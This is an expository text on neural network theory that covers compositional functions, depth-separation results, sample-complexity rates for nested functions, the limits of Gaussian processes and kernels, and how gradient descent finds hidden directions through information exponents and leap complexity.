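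The guarantee does not hold if the network has the wrong tree. For example, a tree that first combines $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ cannot represent $x_1x_3+x_2x_4$ exactly with continuous nodes. Any two different values of $(x_1,x_2)$ give different outputs for some $(x_3,x_4)$, so the node that combines $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have to map every pair to a different number, which no continuous function can do.

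### Does a nested function really need depth?

The two unit counts apply to different sets of targets. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any method whose parameters vary continuously with the target needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters to approximate every function in a smooth class of $d$ variables to within $\varepsilon$. But this guarantees only that some function in the class needs that many parameters, and that function need not have a tree structure. Mhaskar and colleagues raise the possibility that the hard functions are pathological.

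Shallow networks can represent some tree-structured functions with few units. The sum $x_1+\dots+x_d$ is a binary tree of additions, yet two ReLU units compute it exactly. Parity, the product of $d$ inputs that are each $\pm1$, needs only one hidden layer of about $d$ ReLU units. The product depends only on how many inputs are $-1$, and therefore only on the sum of the inputs. This sum takes $d+1$ values, and a piecewise linear function of it can match the product at all of them. Poggio and colleagues state that a deep network can represent parity with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one, and they cite Håstad's theorem that shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponential size to compute it. That limit does not carry over to ReLU networks.

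A proof that depth is necessary therefore needs a specific target. One standard example uses the tent function on $[0,1]$,

$$T(x)=2\sigma(x)-4\sigma(x-\tfrac12),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it $L$ times gives a sawtooth with $2^{L-1}$ teeth and $2^L$ straight pieces. A deep network needs two units per layer, but a shallow network with $N$ units and one input has at most $N+1$ straight pieces. For $L=20$, that means 40 units for the deep network and over a million for the shallow one.

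Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used such functions to construct, for every $k$, a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that no network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can approximate with an average absolute error below $1/64$. For $k=20$, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a network with at most 20 layers would need more than a million to get below that error. He proved this by counting oscillations, which multiply when layers are composed but only add up when units are added to a layer.

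This separation already appears with a single input, so it does not concern the curse of dimensionality. The sawtooth is hard for a shallow network because it is steep, with a slope of $2^L$. For a function of one variable with slope at most $C$, a shallow network needs only about $C/\varepsilon$ units, as *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The sawtooth is also outside the class of trees that Mhaskar and colleagues consider, because the pieces of those trees have slopes of at most 1. Scaling the tent to slope 1 gives $T/2$, but applying it repeatedly gives the same single tooth as applying it once.

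Eldan and Shamir (2015) found a separation that does depend on dimension. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, they constructed a function that depends almost entirely on the length of $x$. A small network with two hidden layers can represent it, but a network with one hidden layer needs width exponential in $d$ to reduce the error below a fixed constant. The deeper network can compute $x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$ in its first hidden layer and then apply a function of one variable. The shallow network has difficulty because the target oscillates rapidly in every direction and each of its units varies along only one.

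The target's oscillations are essential to this result, since some functions that depend only on the length of the input are easy to approximate with one hidden layer. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) gives a family of such functions for which a width of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is enough in any dimension. For $\|x\|^{2k}$ with $k$ fixed, a width polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ is enough. However, *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) extends the separation to a simple target, the function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside.

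These separations show that extra layers can replace exponentially many units, but not that ordinary targets need the extra layers. Some of the hard functions may also be of little use for learning. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) reviews a result that gradient-based training of deeper networks is likely to fail on targets that depth-three networks cannot approximate efficiently. It also describes an obstacle to proving separations beyond depth four for functions that are quick to compute and not too steep.

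### Counting weights or measuring their size

A count of units ignores how large the weights are. For instance, the construction of $x^2$ above uses few units but multiplies their outputs by $1/h^2$, which can be very large. Weight size is often the more relevant measure for modern networks, which can have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well.

Deep networks can represent the repeated tent function with fewer units than shallow ones, but this advantage disappears when networks are compared by the norm of their weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the norm needed to represent the function grows exponentially with $L$ at every depth.

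For compositional functions, the news is better. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, limited the product of the layers' norms to $B$ and allowed the width to be arbitrarily large. For a binary tree whose pieces have $r$ derivatives, they found an error of at most

$$A(d)\,B^{-r/(c\log_2 d)},$$

where $c$ depends only on the smoothness and $A(d)$ grows as a power of $d$. Solving for $B$ gives $(A(d)/\varepsilon)^{c\log_2 d/r}$. This grows faster than any fixed power of $d$, though much more slowly than an exponential. By this measure, the bound avoids exponential growth but does not reach the polynomial growth of the unit count. Huang and colleagues do not know whether it is the best possible.

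### The claim about all efficiently computable functions

The tree theorem would explain little if few real targets were compositional, but Poggio and Fraser (2024) argue in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* that compositional functions are a very broad class. They call a function compositionally sparse if it is made up of component functions, their number polynomial in $d$, that each take at most a constant number $t$ of inputs. They claim that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has this form. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) give a proof in *Position* and argue that this structure drives the success of deep networks.

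The proof starts with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. If the machine finishes in $T$ steps, we can write the tape after each step as a row of a grid, and record the machine's internal state in the cell it is reading. Each cell depends only on three neighbouring cells in the row above. A fixed number of logic gates can compute this update, so the whole calculation becomes a circuit whose size is polynomial in $T$. Danhofer and colleagues cite a smaller construction with about $T\log T$ gates. We can split any gate with many inputs into two-input gates. An AND of 12 inputs, for example, becomes 11 gates in four levels.

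The circuit is already a compositionally sparse function. To turn it into a neural network, we replace each gate with a few ReLU units. For inputs of 0 and 1,

$$\begin{aligned}\text{AND}(x,y)&=\sigma(x+y-1),\\ \text{OR}(x,y)&=1-\sigma(1-x-y),\\ \text{NOT}(x)&=1-x.\end{aligned}$$

These formulas are exact, so errors do not build up even in a circuit with thousands of levels. The tree theorem for smooth pieces cannot guarantee this, because its error bound contains $K^{L-1}$.

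Real-valued functions require a choice of precision. Poggio represents the network's inputs and outputs as binary digits and shows that if the function can be computed in time polynomial in the number of bits, the network's size is also polynomial in the number of bits. Each extra output bit halves the error $\varepsilon$, so the size grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Small networks can represent only functions that are efficiently computable, which rules out most functions. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions that assign a yes-or-no answer to every list of 20 bits, but circuits with 1,000 two-input gates can compute at most about $2^{24{,}000}$ of them.

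### Why this does not identify learnable tasks

The broadest form of the thesis, presented in *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026), is that compositional sparsity provides a unified explanation of why deep learning avoids the curse of dimensionality, why optimisation remains tractable and why networks generalise well.

Recognising a face and encrypting a message are both efficiently computable, so both are compositionally sparse. Compositional sparsity therefore cannot explain why a network learns the first from examples but not the second. It also doesn't set neural networks apart, because an ordinary computer program can also represent any such function compactly. Finding the right program from its inputs and outputs is a separate problem.

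Danhofer and colleagues accept this limit, describing compositional sparsity as necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. They cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn all functions with small circuits. The functions in that result can be represented with few parameters, which conflicts with the argument in *A Perspective* that gradient-based optimisation avoids the curse because the number of parameters is not exponential.

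Poggio's more defensible argument for learnability is that each piece takes few examples to learn because it has few inputs. But this requires training data that include the inputs and outputs of each piece. For a binary tree, that means the intermediate value at every node as well as the original inputs and the final output. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that the large text collections used to train language models may supply this information, because they also contain intermediate results.

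*A Perspective* also makes a testable prediction about transformers, the networks behind current language models. If the thesis is right, most weights in their feed-forward layers should be removable, leaving each unit with a number of connections that does not depend on the network's width. Poggio cites reports of language models that still work well after losing up to 99% of their weights. Such results would be evidence about trained networks, but the prediction does not follow from the theorem, which guarantees only that a sparse network exists for every efficiently computable function. Training might find a dense network that computes the same function.

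In 2016, Poggio and colleagues wrote that "compositionality is not enough" and that it was unclear why practical problems should belong to the favourable subclasses. Poggio and Fraser leave open whether training can find a network that matches one of the target function's sparse graphs, and suggest that discovering such a graph may be the main challenge in machine learning. Danhofer and colleagues ask which graphs a learner can infer from data, how much information about intermediate steps it needs, and whether gradient descent can find the pieces unaided. A function usually has many sparse decompositions, so they also ask which one gradient descent would find.

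## How many examples nested functions need, and why a fixed kernel needs more

A network needs few parameters to represent a smooth nested function, so it should need fewer examples to learn one. Schmidt-Hieber's *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* shows that for nested functions, Stone's rate holds with the input dimension $d$ replaced by the number of inputs to each piece. Deep networks can reach this rate, but kernel methods cannot, because their features are fixed before any labels are used.

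### The rate for nested functions

Let the inputs lie in the unit cube and the labels carry Gaussian noise. The target is a chain of $L$ levels,

$$f^*=g_L\circ g_{L-1}\circ\dots\circ g_1,$$

where each $g_i$ turns one list of numbers into another. Every number that $g_i$ returns depends on at most $t_i$ numbers from the level below, through a function with $r_i$ derivatives. A binary tree has $t_i=2$ at every level. Fractional values of $r_i$ describe functions rougher than Lipschitz. The square root, for example, has $r=1/2$ because it is infinitely steep at zero.

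A rough function late in the chain magnifies errors made earlier. If the last step is a square root, an error of 0.0001 near zero becomes an error of 0.01. A smooth late function does no such damage, but it cannot repair earlier roughness either. The effective smoothness of level $i$ is therefore

$$r_i^*=r_i\prod_{\ell>i}\min(r_\ell,1),$$

and the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, is that of the worst level:

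$$\max_i\; n^{-2r_i^*/(2r_i^*+t_i)}.$$

Suppose there are two levels with two inputs per piece, $r_1=2$ and $r_2=1/2$. The first level has effective smoothness 1 and exponent $1/2$. The second has exponent $1/3$, which is the exponent for the whole function. If every piece has $t$ inputs and the same $r\ge1$, the rate is simply

$$n^{-2r/(2r+t)}.$$

A function usually has several decompositions, and the theorem applies to whichever gives the fastest rate. For example, an additive model avoids the curse even though one of its steps adds $d$ inputs. A sum has infinitely many derivatives, so we may treat it as having $rd$ of them, and its exponent is then $2rd/(2rd+d)=2r/(2r+1)$. This is the rate of a one-variable function, in agreement with older results on additive models.

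No method can do better, because the class of nested functions includes ordinary functions of $t$ variables. We can put an arbitrary $t$-variable function at the worst level and let the other levels pass its value along, so Stone's lower bound for $t$ variables applies.

### A worked example, and the constants it leaves out

For a binary tree with $d=64$ inputs whose pieces have two derivatives, the exponent is $4/6$, or about 0.67. Without the tree structure it would be $4/68$, or about 0.06. If we set all constants to one and ignore logarithms, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes 1,000 examples with the structure and $10^{34}$ without it.

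The figure of 1,000 is far too optimistic as a guarantee. Schmidt-Hieber's upper bound contains an extra factor of $\log^3 n$, which is about 330 at $n=1{,}000$. Even if the bound's constant is one, the bound does not fall to 0.01 until $n$ reaches about 800 million. Schmidt-Hieber suspects the logarithms come from the method of proof.

The constants also depend on $d$. For this tree, the proof's bound on the network's approximation error contains a factor of $d^2/4$, even with the smallest smoothness constants the proof allows. For $d=64$ this factor is 1,024, and the bound on the squared error contains its square, about a million. The dependence is worse for a product of $d$ one-variable functions, where the smoothness constant in the proof grows at least as fast as $2^d$. The general theorem therefore defeats the curse only in a weak sense, because the constants in its bound can still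 grow exponentially with $d$.

### Balancing approximation against complexity

The proof considers the network that best fits the examples among all networks with at most $s$ nonzero weights. As in the bound from Ou and Bölcskei, its test error has one part for approximation and one for complexity. With $s$ weights, a network can approximate a function of $t$ variables with $r$ derivatives to within about $s^{-r/t}$. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable networks grows roughly in proportion to $s$. Apart from constants and logarithms, the squared test error is at most

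$$s^{-2r/t}+\frac{s}{n}.$$

The two terms balance at $s=n^{t/(2r+t)}$, which gives the rate above. With a million examples and $r=t=2$, $s$ is about 100 weights per piece. An unstructured function of 64 variables would need about 440,000 weights, nearly one for every two examples, and noise would dominate the fit.

Only the nonzero weights count towards $s$, so the network may have far more weights in total than there are examples. All the weights in Schmidt-Hieber's construction also lie between $-1$ and $1$, whereas the constructions for smooth activation functions described earlier need weights that grow without limit.

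The theorem does not show how to find the best-fitting network. Its bound depends on $\Delta$, the expected gap between the training error of the network found and the lowest training error in the class. The network attains the rate, including its logarithmic factors, if $\Delta$ is no larger than that rate; otherwise, its test error is proportional to $\Delta$. A bound on $\Delta$ for gradient descent would complete the argument, but the theorem does not provide one. Schmidt-Hieber mentions, as a possible proof strategy, a heuristic from the physics of disordered magnets, according to which all local minima of the training error lie in a band just above the global minimum.

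### Networks without enforced sparsity

The theorem fixes how many weights are nonzero but not which ones, so finding the best fit would involve searching over patterns of connections. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, showed that this sparsity is unnecessary, because fully connected ReLU networks achieve similar rates for a slightly more general class of nested functions. These networks can have fixed width and depth that grows with $n$, or depth of order $\log n$ and width that grows with $n$.

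It may seem surprising that a narrow, very deep network does as well as a sparse one. With $W$ weights and fixed width, it approximates a $t$-variable function to within about $W^{-2r/t}$, which is twice the exponent of a shallower network with as many weights. But depth also makes each weight more flexible. The complexity term is roughly the number of weights times the depth, divided by $n$, and at fixed width the depth is proportional to $W$. The squared error is then about

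$$W^{-4r/t}+\frac{W^2}{n},$$

which is the earlier expression with $s=W^2$. The two effects cancel and the rate is unchanged.

Kohler and Langer include a short Python program to show how easy it is to set up such a network. The program trains with Adam, but their theorem is about the network with the lowest training error.

Connecting all the units of a wide, sparse network roughly squares its number of weights, so a 2021 bound by Farrell and colleagues gave fully connected networks of moderate depth a rate of only $n^{-r/(r+d)}$ for functions of $d$ variables. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, recovered Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors by building a network with only the square root of the original width. Tang splits the input variables into two halves. If each half needs $N$ local patterns, products of one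 pattern from each half supply all $N^2$ patterns for the full input, so the network only has to compute $2N$ patterns directly.

The same construction gives the rate $n^{-2r/(2r+t)}$ for nested functions. The constant depends on the number of nodes in the target's graph, including the inputs, so the tree with 64 inputs counts as 127 nodes. Tang nevertheless states that the constant does not depend on $d$. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* combines another fully connected construction with an estimator that tolerates some corrupted examples. The estimator reaches the minimax rate for nested functions when the data are clean.

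All these results balance a number of weights against the number of examples, so they do not cover networks with many more active weights than examples. The norm-based analysis of Huang and colleagues does cover them. For a binary tree whose pieces have $r$ derivatives, the best-fitting network under their norm limit has an error of at most about

$$n^{-r/(c\log_2 d+2r)},$$

where $c=8$ for $r=2$. With $d=64$ the exponent is 0.038. That is lower than the 0.059 that Stone's rate gives for 64-variable functions with no structure at all, so at this size the bound shows no benefit from composition. Among trees whose number of inputs is a power of two, the benefit first appears at $d=128$. At $d=1{,}024$ it is substantial, with exponents of 0.024 and 0.004.

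The exponent still shrinks as $d$ grows, though only like $1/\log d$. The number of examples needed for a fixed error is therefore polynomial in $d$, but the power of $d$ rises as the error falls. If the number of levels stays fixed, the exponent does not depend on $d$. The rate is slow partly because the complexity term in the proof falls as $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$. Huang and colleagues know of no matching lower bound.

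### When composition does not reduce complexity

Nesting alone does not make a function easier to learn. Any function can be written as $g(h(x))$ by letting $h$ be the function itself and letting $g$ return its input unchanged. The fast rates require each piece to have few inputs or to be very simple, as a sum is. Hammond (2026), in *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors*, studies what happens between these extremes, with targets of the form

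$$f^*(x)=g\big(Ax+\Delta h(x)\big).$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the $d$ inputs to $t$ numbers, $g$ is a smooth function of those $t$ numbers, and $\Delta h$ is a nonlinear correction that may depend on all $d$ inputs. Let $\eta$ be the size of the correction, including its derivatives, and let $r_h$ be its number of derivatives. In the simplest case, the squared error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{td\log n}{n}+n^{-2r/(2r+t)}+\eta^{2d/(2r_h+d)}\,n^{-2r_h/(2r_h+d)}.$$

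The first term comes from learning the $td$ entries of $A$, the second from learning $g$, and the third from learning the correction. The third term brings back the full dimension $d$ unless $\eta$ is small.

This last term reflects a real difficulty of the class, not just a weakness of the proof. If $A=0$ and $g$ returns its first input, the target is the correction, which can be any smooth function of $d$ variables up to size $\eta$. So even a small nonlinear part that mixes all the inputs makes the class high-dimensional.

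The formula understates how slowly the error can fall, because Hammond's theorem covers only corrections with $r_h>d/2$. Under that condition, even the third term falls faster than $n^{-1/2}$. For $d=64$ the correction needs at least 33 derivatives, the kind of smoothness that Favero calls implausible. Rougher corrections can be much harder to learn.

Hammond links the size of the correction to the shape of the data. Suppose the inputs lie in a thin band around a circle and the label depends only on the nearest point of the circle. The label is then constant along lines perpendicular to the circle, which fan out. A linear feature is constant along parallel lines, so it cannot match the label exactly. The correction needed is proportional to the curvature. In this two-dimensional example, Hammond proves that if the correction is too small for the curvature, the error cannot fall below some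 positive value.

For a closed surface, the argument covers the data with $J$ patches and fits a separate model on each, which in effect divides the number of examples by $J$. The bound on $J$ contains a factor $(D/\rho)^{d-t}$, where $D$ is the diameter of the surface and $\rho$ is the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. For a sphere, this factor is a constant. For a surface that coils tightly through space, it can grow exponentially with $d$, so low-dimensional data do not guarantee a small sample size. The estimator is also impractical because it searches an exponentially long list of candidate functions, and Hammond describes it as a device of proof.

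### What Gaussian processes miss

Results on Gaussian process regression limit how close a fixed kernel can come to the minimax rate. Gaussian process regression is Bayesian inference whose prior is a Gaussian random function with a chosen kernel as its covariance. With noisy labels, its posterior mean equals the prediction of kernel ridge regression with the same kernel, so a limit on one also applies to the other.

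Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, considered targets of the form

$$f^*(x)=h\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d g_i(x_i)\Big),$$

where $h$ and all the $g_i$ are Lipschitz functions of one variable. They measured the unsquared error, which halves every exponent. The minimax rate is $n^{-1/3}$ up to logarithms. No Gaussian process can achieve a worst-case error that falls faster than

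$$n^{-(2+d)/(4+4d)},$$

whatever its kernel. The kernel may even change with $n$, as long as it does not depend on the labels. For Gaussian processes built from wavelets, which are wave-like patterns confined to small regions, the limit is $n^{-1/(2+d)}$.

| $d$ | Best method | Limit for any Gaussian process | Limit for wavelet processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0.083 |
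| 64 | 0.333 | 0.254 | 0.015 |

The entries are exponents for the unsquared error. The wavelet limit is Stone's rate for arbitrary Lipschitz functions of $d$ variables, so these processes gain nothing from the structure. Schmidt-Hieber earlier found the same limit for estimators that sum any chosen subset of wavelets. The reason is easiest to see for a function of the sum $x_1+\dots+x_d$, whose fine detail runs diagonally across the cube and passes through a large share of its small cells. A wavelet method has to learn the detail separately in each of these cells, although one function of one variable describes it everywhere.

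The limit for arbitrary Gaussian processes is much weaker. Its exponent never drops below $1/4$, so it doesn't rule out halving the error with 16 times as many examples, compared with 8 times for the best method. The limit therefore proves a gap between Gaussian processes and the best method, but not a curse of dimensionality. The bound for the average prediction also holds only when $n\ge2(d+2)!$, which is 240 for $d=3$ but almost a billion for $d=10$.

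Giordano and colleagues conjectured that a stronger limit holds and left open whether every Gaussian process suffers from the curse of dimensionality. *Deep Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Inference in Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2023) extends the comparison to data observed through a nonlinear transformation, but proves lower bounds only for specific Gaussian processes.

### A calculation with cosines

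A short calculation indicates that the curse is general. Let each $k_i$ be $-1$, 0 or 1, and take the targets

$$f_k(x)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\cos\big(2\pi(k_1x_1+\dots+k_dx_d)\big).$$

They all belong to the class above, with $g_i(x_i)=k_ix_i$ and $h(u)=\cos(2\pi u)/(2\pi)$. If we leave out $k=0$ and count $k$ and $-k$ as one, there are $m=(3^d-1)/2$ of them. For uniform inputs they are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of $a^2=1/(8\pi^2)$, or about 0.013.

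Giordano and colleagues work in an idealised setting where the examples give a noisy measurement of every component of the target, with variance $1/n$. A Gaussian process multiplies these measurements by factors that it fixes in advance. Any of the $m$ cosines could be the target, so in the worst case it can do no better than to use the same factor $w$ for all of them. Its squared error is then

$$(1-w)^2a^2+\frac{m w^2}{n}\;\ge\;a^2\,\frac{m}{m+na^2}.$$

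The first term on the left is the part of the target that the method discards. The second is the noise that enters through all $m$ components, although only one of them matters.

For $d=64$, $m$ is about $1.7\times10^{30}$. Even a trillion examples leave the error almost exactly at $a^2$, the error of always predicting zero, and halving it takes about $10^{32}$ examples. By contrast, a method that picks the one cosine that best matches the labels needs only about $2\ln(m)/a^2$ examples, or 11,000. Trying $10^{30}$ cosines one by one is impossible, so this comparison is about the information in the examples, not computing time.

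We get the rate by letting the frequencies grow with $n$. If the $k_i$ are whole numbers up to $M$ in size and we divide each cosine by $M$ to keep $h$ Lipschitz, there are about $M^d$ targets of size about $1/M$. Setting $M=n^{1/(2+d)}$ balances the terms and gives an unsquared error of order $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, the same limit as for wavelets. Andrew Barron used similar cosines in 1993 to show that no fixed set of basis functions can avoid the curse on a class of functions that networks with one hidden layer approximate well.

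### Deep Gaussian processes

A deep Gaussian process, made by nesting Gaussian processes inside one another, is a Bayesian counterpart of a deep network. Unlike a single Gaussian process, it does not correspond to a fixed kernel. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) proves that a suitable version attains the minimax rate for nested functions, up to logarithmic factors, without being given the target's graph or smoothness in advance.

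Their method first assigns a probability to every possible graph, with a heavy penalty on large ones, and places a Gaussian process at each node. Nesting random functions tends to produce wild behaviour, which they illustrate with one Brownian path inside another. They therefore keep only draws close to sufficiently smooth functions. Given the examples, Bayes' rule shifts the probability towards graphs that fit well and have fast rates.

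The guarantee holds only for astronomically large samples, because the penalty restricts the method to graphs with at most about $\log(2\log n)$ nodes, including the inputs. A graph with 64 inputs is allowed only when $n$ has more than $10^{27}$ digits. Limiting the graph's size in advance would allow a milder penalty, but the method would still have to consider an enormous number of graphs. Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber call their analysis a proof of concept.

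### Why kernels miss a few relevant directions

The cosine targets are hard for a kernel because each varies along a single unknown direction. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, explains this difficulty by comparing two ways to penalise the same infinitely wide network. With one hidden layer and a unit for every direction $v$, the network computes

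$$f(x)=\int \sigma(v\cdot x)\,p(v)\,d\tau(v),$$

where $\tau$ spreads the units evenly over all directions and $p(v)$ is the output weight of each. A penalty on $\int p^2\,d\tau$ gives a kernel method. A penalty on $\int|p|\,d\tau$ gives a method that can concentrate on a few units.

To approximate a single unit, the weights must concentrate on a small fraction $\delta$ of the directions, where $p=1/\delta$. The integral of $|p|$ is 1 however small $\delta$ is, but the integral of $p^2$ is $1/\delta$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. In high dimensions, even a rough approximation requires a tiny $\delta$, because only a fraction of about $\theta^{d-1}$ of directions lie within an angle $\theta$ of a given one. With 64 inputs and an angle of 0.1 radians, the squared kernel norm is on the order of $10^{63}$, ignoring constants. A single ReLU unit, one of the simplest functions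 for the network, is therefore too complicated for the kernel.

Bach proved that the $\int|p|$ penalty adapts to an unknown subspace. If the target depends on $t$ unknown combinations of the inputs, the excess loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt d\;n^{-1/(t+3)}\log n,$$

compared with $n^{-1/(d+3)}\log n$ without this assumption. These bounds are for losses that grow no faster than linearly, so they are not directly comparable with squared-error rates. For $t=2$ and $d=64$, the exponents are 0.2 and 0.015.

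Here too, the difficulty moves from the number of examples to the computation. Fitting the network means repeatedly finding the best new unit to add, which is NP-hard for ReLU units. Bach looked for easier substitutes for this step, but the guarantees for those that ran in polynomial time required exponentially many examples. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can avoid that requirement.

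A kernel's disadvantage also depends on how the inputs are distributed. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) considers targets that depend on $t$ out of $d$ directions. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, a standard kernel gives relevant and irrelevant directions equal weight. If they vary more in the relevant directions, the kernel's measure of similarity depends more on those directions, and the curse of dimensionality is milder.

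For a rough calculation, suppose that $t$ of the $d$ input directions are relevant, and that each has $s$ times the variance of each other direction. One relevant direction then accounts for about $1/(t+d/s)$ of the total variance, so $t+d/s$ replaces $d$ in the estimate of how many examples are needed. With $d=1{,}000$ and $t=10$, learning a polynomial of degree three takes about a billion examples when $s=1$ and about 8,000 when $s=100$.

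The paper proposes that images have this property, which would explain why kernels come close to networks on some image tasks. In its experiments, adding noise to images in directions that carry little information about the label reduced the accuracy of kernel methods much more than that of neural networks.

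## How gradient descent finds structure that was not built in

Bach left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can find a few relevant directions without exponentially many examples. Gradient descent can find them for polynomial targets and Gaussian inputs, with a number of examples that grows only as a power of $d$. The power depends largely on whether the labels correlate with the simple parts of the target before the network has learned the rest.

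### One hidden direction

The simplest such target is $f^*(x)=g(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is an unknown unit vector. For Gaussian inputs, $z=u\cdot x$ is also Gaussian, and we can write $g$ as a combination of the Hermite polynomials $1, z, z^2-1, z^3-3z, \ldots$, which are uncorrelated. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines the information exponent $k$, which for these targets is the lowest degree above zero whose coefficient $c_k$ is nonzero.

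Suppose the learner knows $g$ and only has to find $u$, starting from a random unit vector $w$. Let $m=w\cdot u$ be their overlap. Apart from noise, the expected squared error is

$$2\sum_j c_j^2\,(1-m^j),$$

so near $m=0$ its slope is proportional to $m^{k-1}$. A random start has an overlap of only about $d^{-1/2}$. With $d=10{,}000$, the slope is about 1 for $k=1$ but 0.0001 for $k=3$, ignoring constants.

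In single-pass training, each step uses one new example, so the number of steps equals $n$. If the step size is $\eta/d$, each example increases the overlap by about $(\eta/d)\,m^{k-1}$. For $k\ge3$, doubling the initial overlap therefore takes about $d^{k/2}/\eta$ examples. Noise also moves $m$ at random by about $\eta/d$ per example, or $\eta\sqrt n/d$ in total. To keep this below the initial overlap we need $\eta\le\sqrt{d/n}$, and combining the two conditions gives

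$$n\ge d^{\,k-1}.$$

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this rate is correct up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding numbers are about $d$ for $k=1$ and $d\log d$ for $k=2$.

A small change in the target can make it much harder to learn. The function $z^3$ has $k=1$, because it equals $(z^3-3z)+3z$. Subtracting $3z$ gives a function with $k=3$ and raises the number of examples gradient descent needs from order $d$ to order $d^2$. A kernel that treats all directions alike needs about $d^3$ examples for either function.

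Gradient descent uses nearly all its examples to reach the first appreciable overlap. In simulations with $d=3{,}000$, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for $z^2$ and 90 million for $z^3-3z$, and in both runs the overlap became noticeable only after most of the run had passed. When they started from an overlap of 0.5, gradient descent learned both targets quickly.

### Staircases and leaps

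With several hidden variables, learning one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown inputs out of $d$, where every input is $\pm1$:

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2x_3.$$

Early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent changes the weight $w_i$ of a hidden unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ in proportion to the average of $f^*(x)\,x_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$. Expanding $\sigma'$ for small weights gives the following leading terms, with constants that depend on $\sigma$ omitted.

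| Weight | $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $1$ | $w_2w_3$ |
| $w_2$ | $w_1$ | $w_1w_3$ |
| $w_3$ | $w_1w_2$ | $w_1w_2$ |

For the first function, $w_1$ grows immediately because $x_1$ alone correlates with the label. Once $w_1$ is large, the term $x_1x_2$ makes $w_2$ grow, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ together then make $w_3$ grow. For the product alone, the signal for each weight depends on the other two. All three weights start at about $d^{-1/2}$, so the initial signal is only about $1/d$, or 0.001 for $d=1{,}000$.

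Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network in the feature-learning regime can learn the first function from a number of examples proportional to $d$, but cannot learn the second from that many. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of $d^3$ examples for either function.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) generalises the comparison. It writes the target as a sum of products of inputs and orders the products so that the largest number of new variables introduced by any one product is as small as possible. That number is the leap. The two functions above have leaps of 1 and 3. For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new variable counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. The leap therefore equals the information exponent when the target depends on a single direction.

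"SGD Learning on Neural Networks: Leap Complexity and Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics" conjectures that single-pass training takes about $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$ examples for a target with leap $k$, if the number of relevant variables is fixed. Adding simpler terms to a product of eight inputs should then greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it.

| Target | Fixed kernel, at least | Single-pass gradient descent |
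|---|---|---|
| $x_1\cdots x_8$ | $d^8$ | $d^7$ |
| $x_1\cdots x_4+x_1\cdots x_8$ | $d^8$ | $d^3$ |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1\cdots x_8$ | $d^8$ | $d$ |

A version of the conjecture has been proved for a class of Gaussian targets with nested products. The proof applies to a procedure that trains the first layer before the second and limits the size of the weights after each step. The conjecture has to exclude some exceptional targets, because certain symmetric functions with leap 1 cannot be learned from order $d$ examples.

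The target in one simulation was the sum of $x_1$ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs, with $d=100$ and both layers trained together. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next group of variables. These drops came after roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, matching the predictions for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

A compositional target can have a large leap. The product $x_1x_2\cdot x_3x_4$ is a small binary tree, but neither pair product correlates with the label, so the function's leap is 4. The tree structure makes the function easy to represent, but it doesn't make it easy for gradient descent to start learning it.

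### Using the same examples twice

The leap describes training that uses each example once. In practice, networks usually train on the same examples many times, which can considerably reduce the resources needed to learn.

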